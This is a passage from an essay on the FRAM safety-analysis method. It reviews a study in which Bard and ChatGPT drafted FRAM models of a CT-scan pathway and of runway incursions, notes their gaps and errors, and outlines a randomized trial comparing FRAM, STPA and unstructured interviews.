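Bard produced eight sensible functions, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. When told of the gap, it added three more, including one for assigning a porter. Many aspects of the functions had no source. When asked to remove all of these aspects, Bard removed only some and suggested that the FRAM model might benefit from further refinement.

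Its account of variability was mostly about mistakes and people not following protocols. It missed a trade-off that one of the researchers knew about, in which a radiologist puts off new requests to finish a difficult report. Its advice on resilience was so general that the researchers called it probably the weakest part. It did better when told to criticise the model as an experienced radiographer, mentioning anxious patients, language barriers, staff shortages and scheduling that is less orderly than the diagram suggests.

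The researchers used ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5, to analyse runway incursions, partly because they knew little about air traffic control. It listed fourteen functions between one aircraft's landing and the next departure. They do not report that either chatbot made up a function, but some of ChatGPT's couplings are wrong. In its model, take-off clearance starts the taxi to the runway, although crews normally taxi first and get that clearance at the runway. Preparing to land requires the landing clearance as an input but must also happen before that clearance. None of the functions covers entering or crossing a runway, which is where an incursion happens. The researchers do not comment on these errors, which supports their warning that gaps may go unnoticed when the analyst does not know the work.

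Sujan, Slater and their co-author call their findings suggestive. They used each chatbot on one case and did not compare the results with a model made by people. Two of them declared an interest. Sujan runs a company that sells FRAM training, and Slater works with a non-profit group that supports FRAM users.

Both chatbots are far out of date, and a current model might well put the taxiing in the right order. Newer work has used language models more often than it has tested them. Carlucci and colleagues, for instance, treated a model's suggestions as candidates to check. No study seems to have scored a recent model's FRAM analysis against a human team's.

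The main limitation would remain even with better chatbots, because their drafts would still be based on what people have published about CT scans in general and not on observations of this hospital's radiologists. If every analyst started from the same chatbot's draft, their FRAM models would also agree more without being more accurate.

### What a fair test would look like

The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* argues that every comparison of methods has confounders. Analysts differ in skill, they learn as they move from one method to the next, and staff may volunteer insights unrelated to the method. These are good reasons to distrust a study with one analyst per method, but a larger study could spread the effects evenly across methods.

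Suppose thirty analysts study five wards, six on each. On every ward, two use FRAM, two use STPA and two interview staff without any diagram. Each analyst is randomly assigned one method and a place in the visiting order, and all get equal time and equal access to staff. Each then lists the combinations of ordinary events that would delay help for a patient, and the unofficial habits that prevent delays. A list of hazards alone would omit the benefits that FRAM is supposed to find.

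For the next six months, observers who have not seen the lists record delays every night, good or bad. People who do not know which method produced each list then score the lists against these records using the Matthews coefficient, so an analyst gains no advantage by listing every combination. Comparing the lists from the two analysts who used the same method on the same ward also provides the missing measure of agreement.

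With ten analysts per method, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points between methods, assuming analysts' hit rates typically differ by about 15 points. That would be enough to show whether FRAM is much better or much worse than STPA. The comparison with analysts who had no diagram may matter more, because if they did as well as the FRAM group, hospitals could keep FRAM's questions and drop its diagrams.
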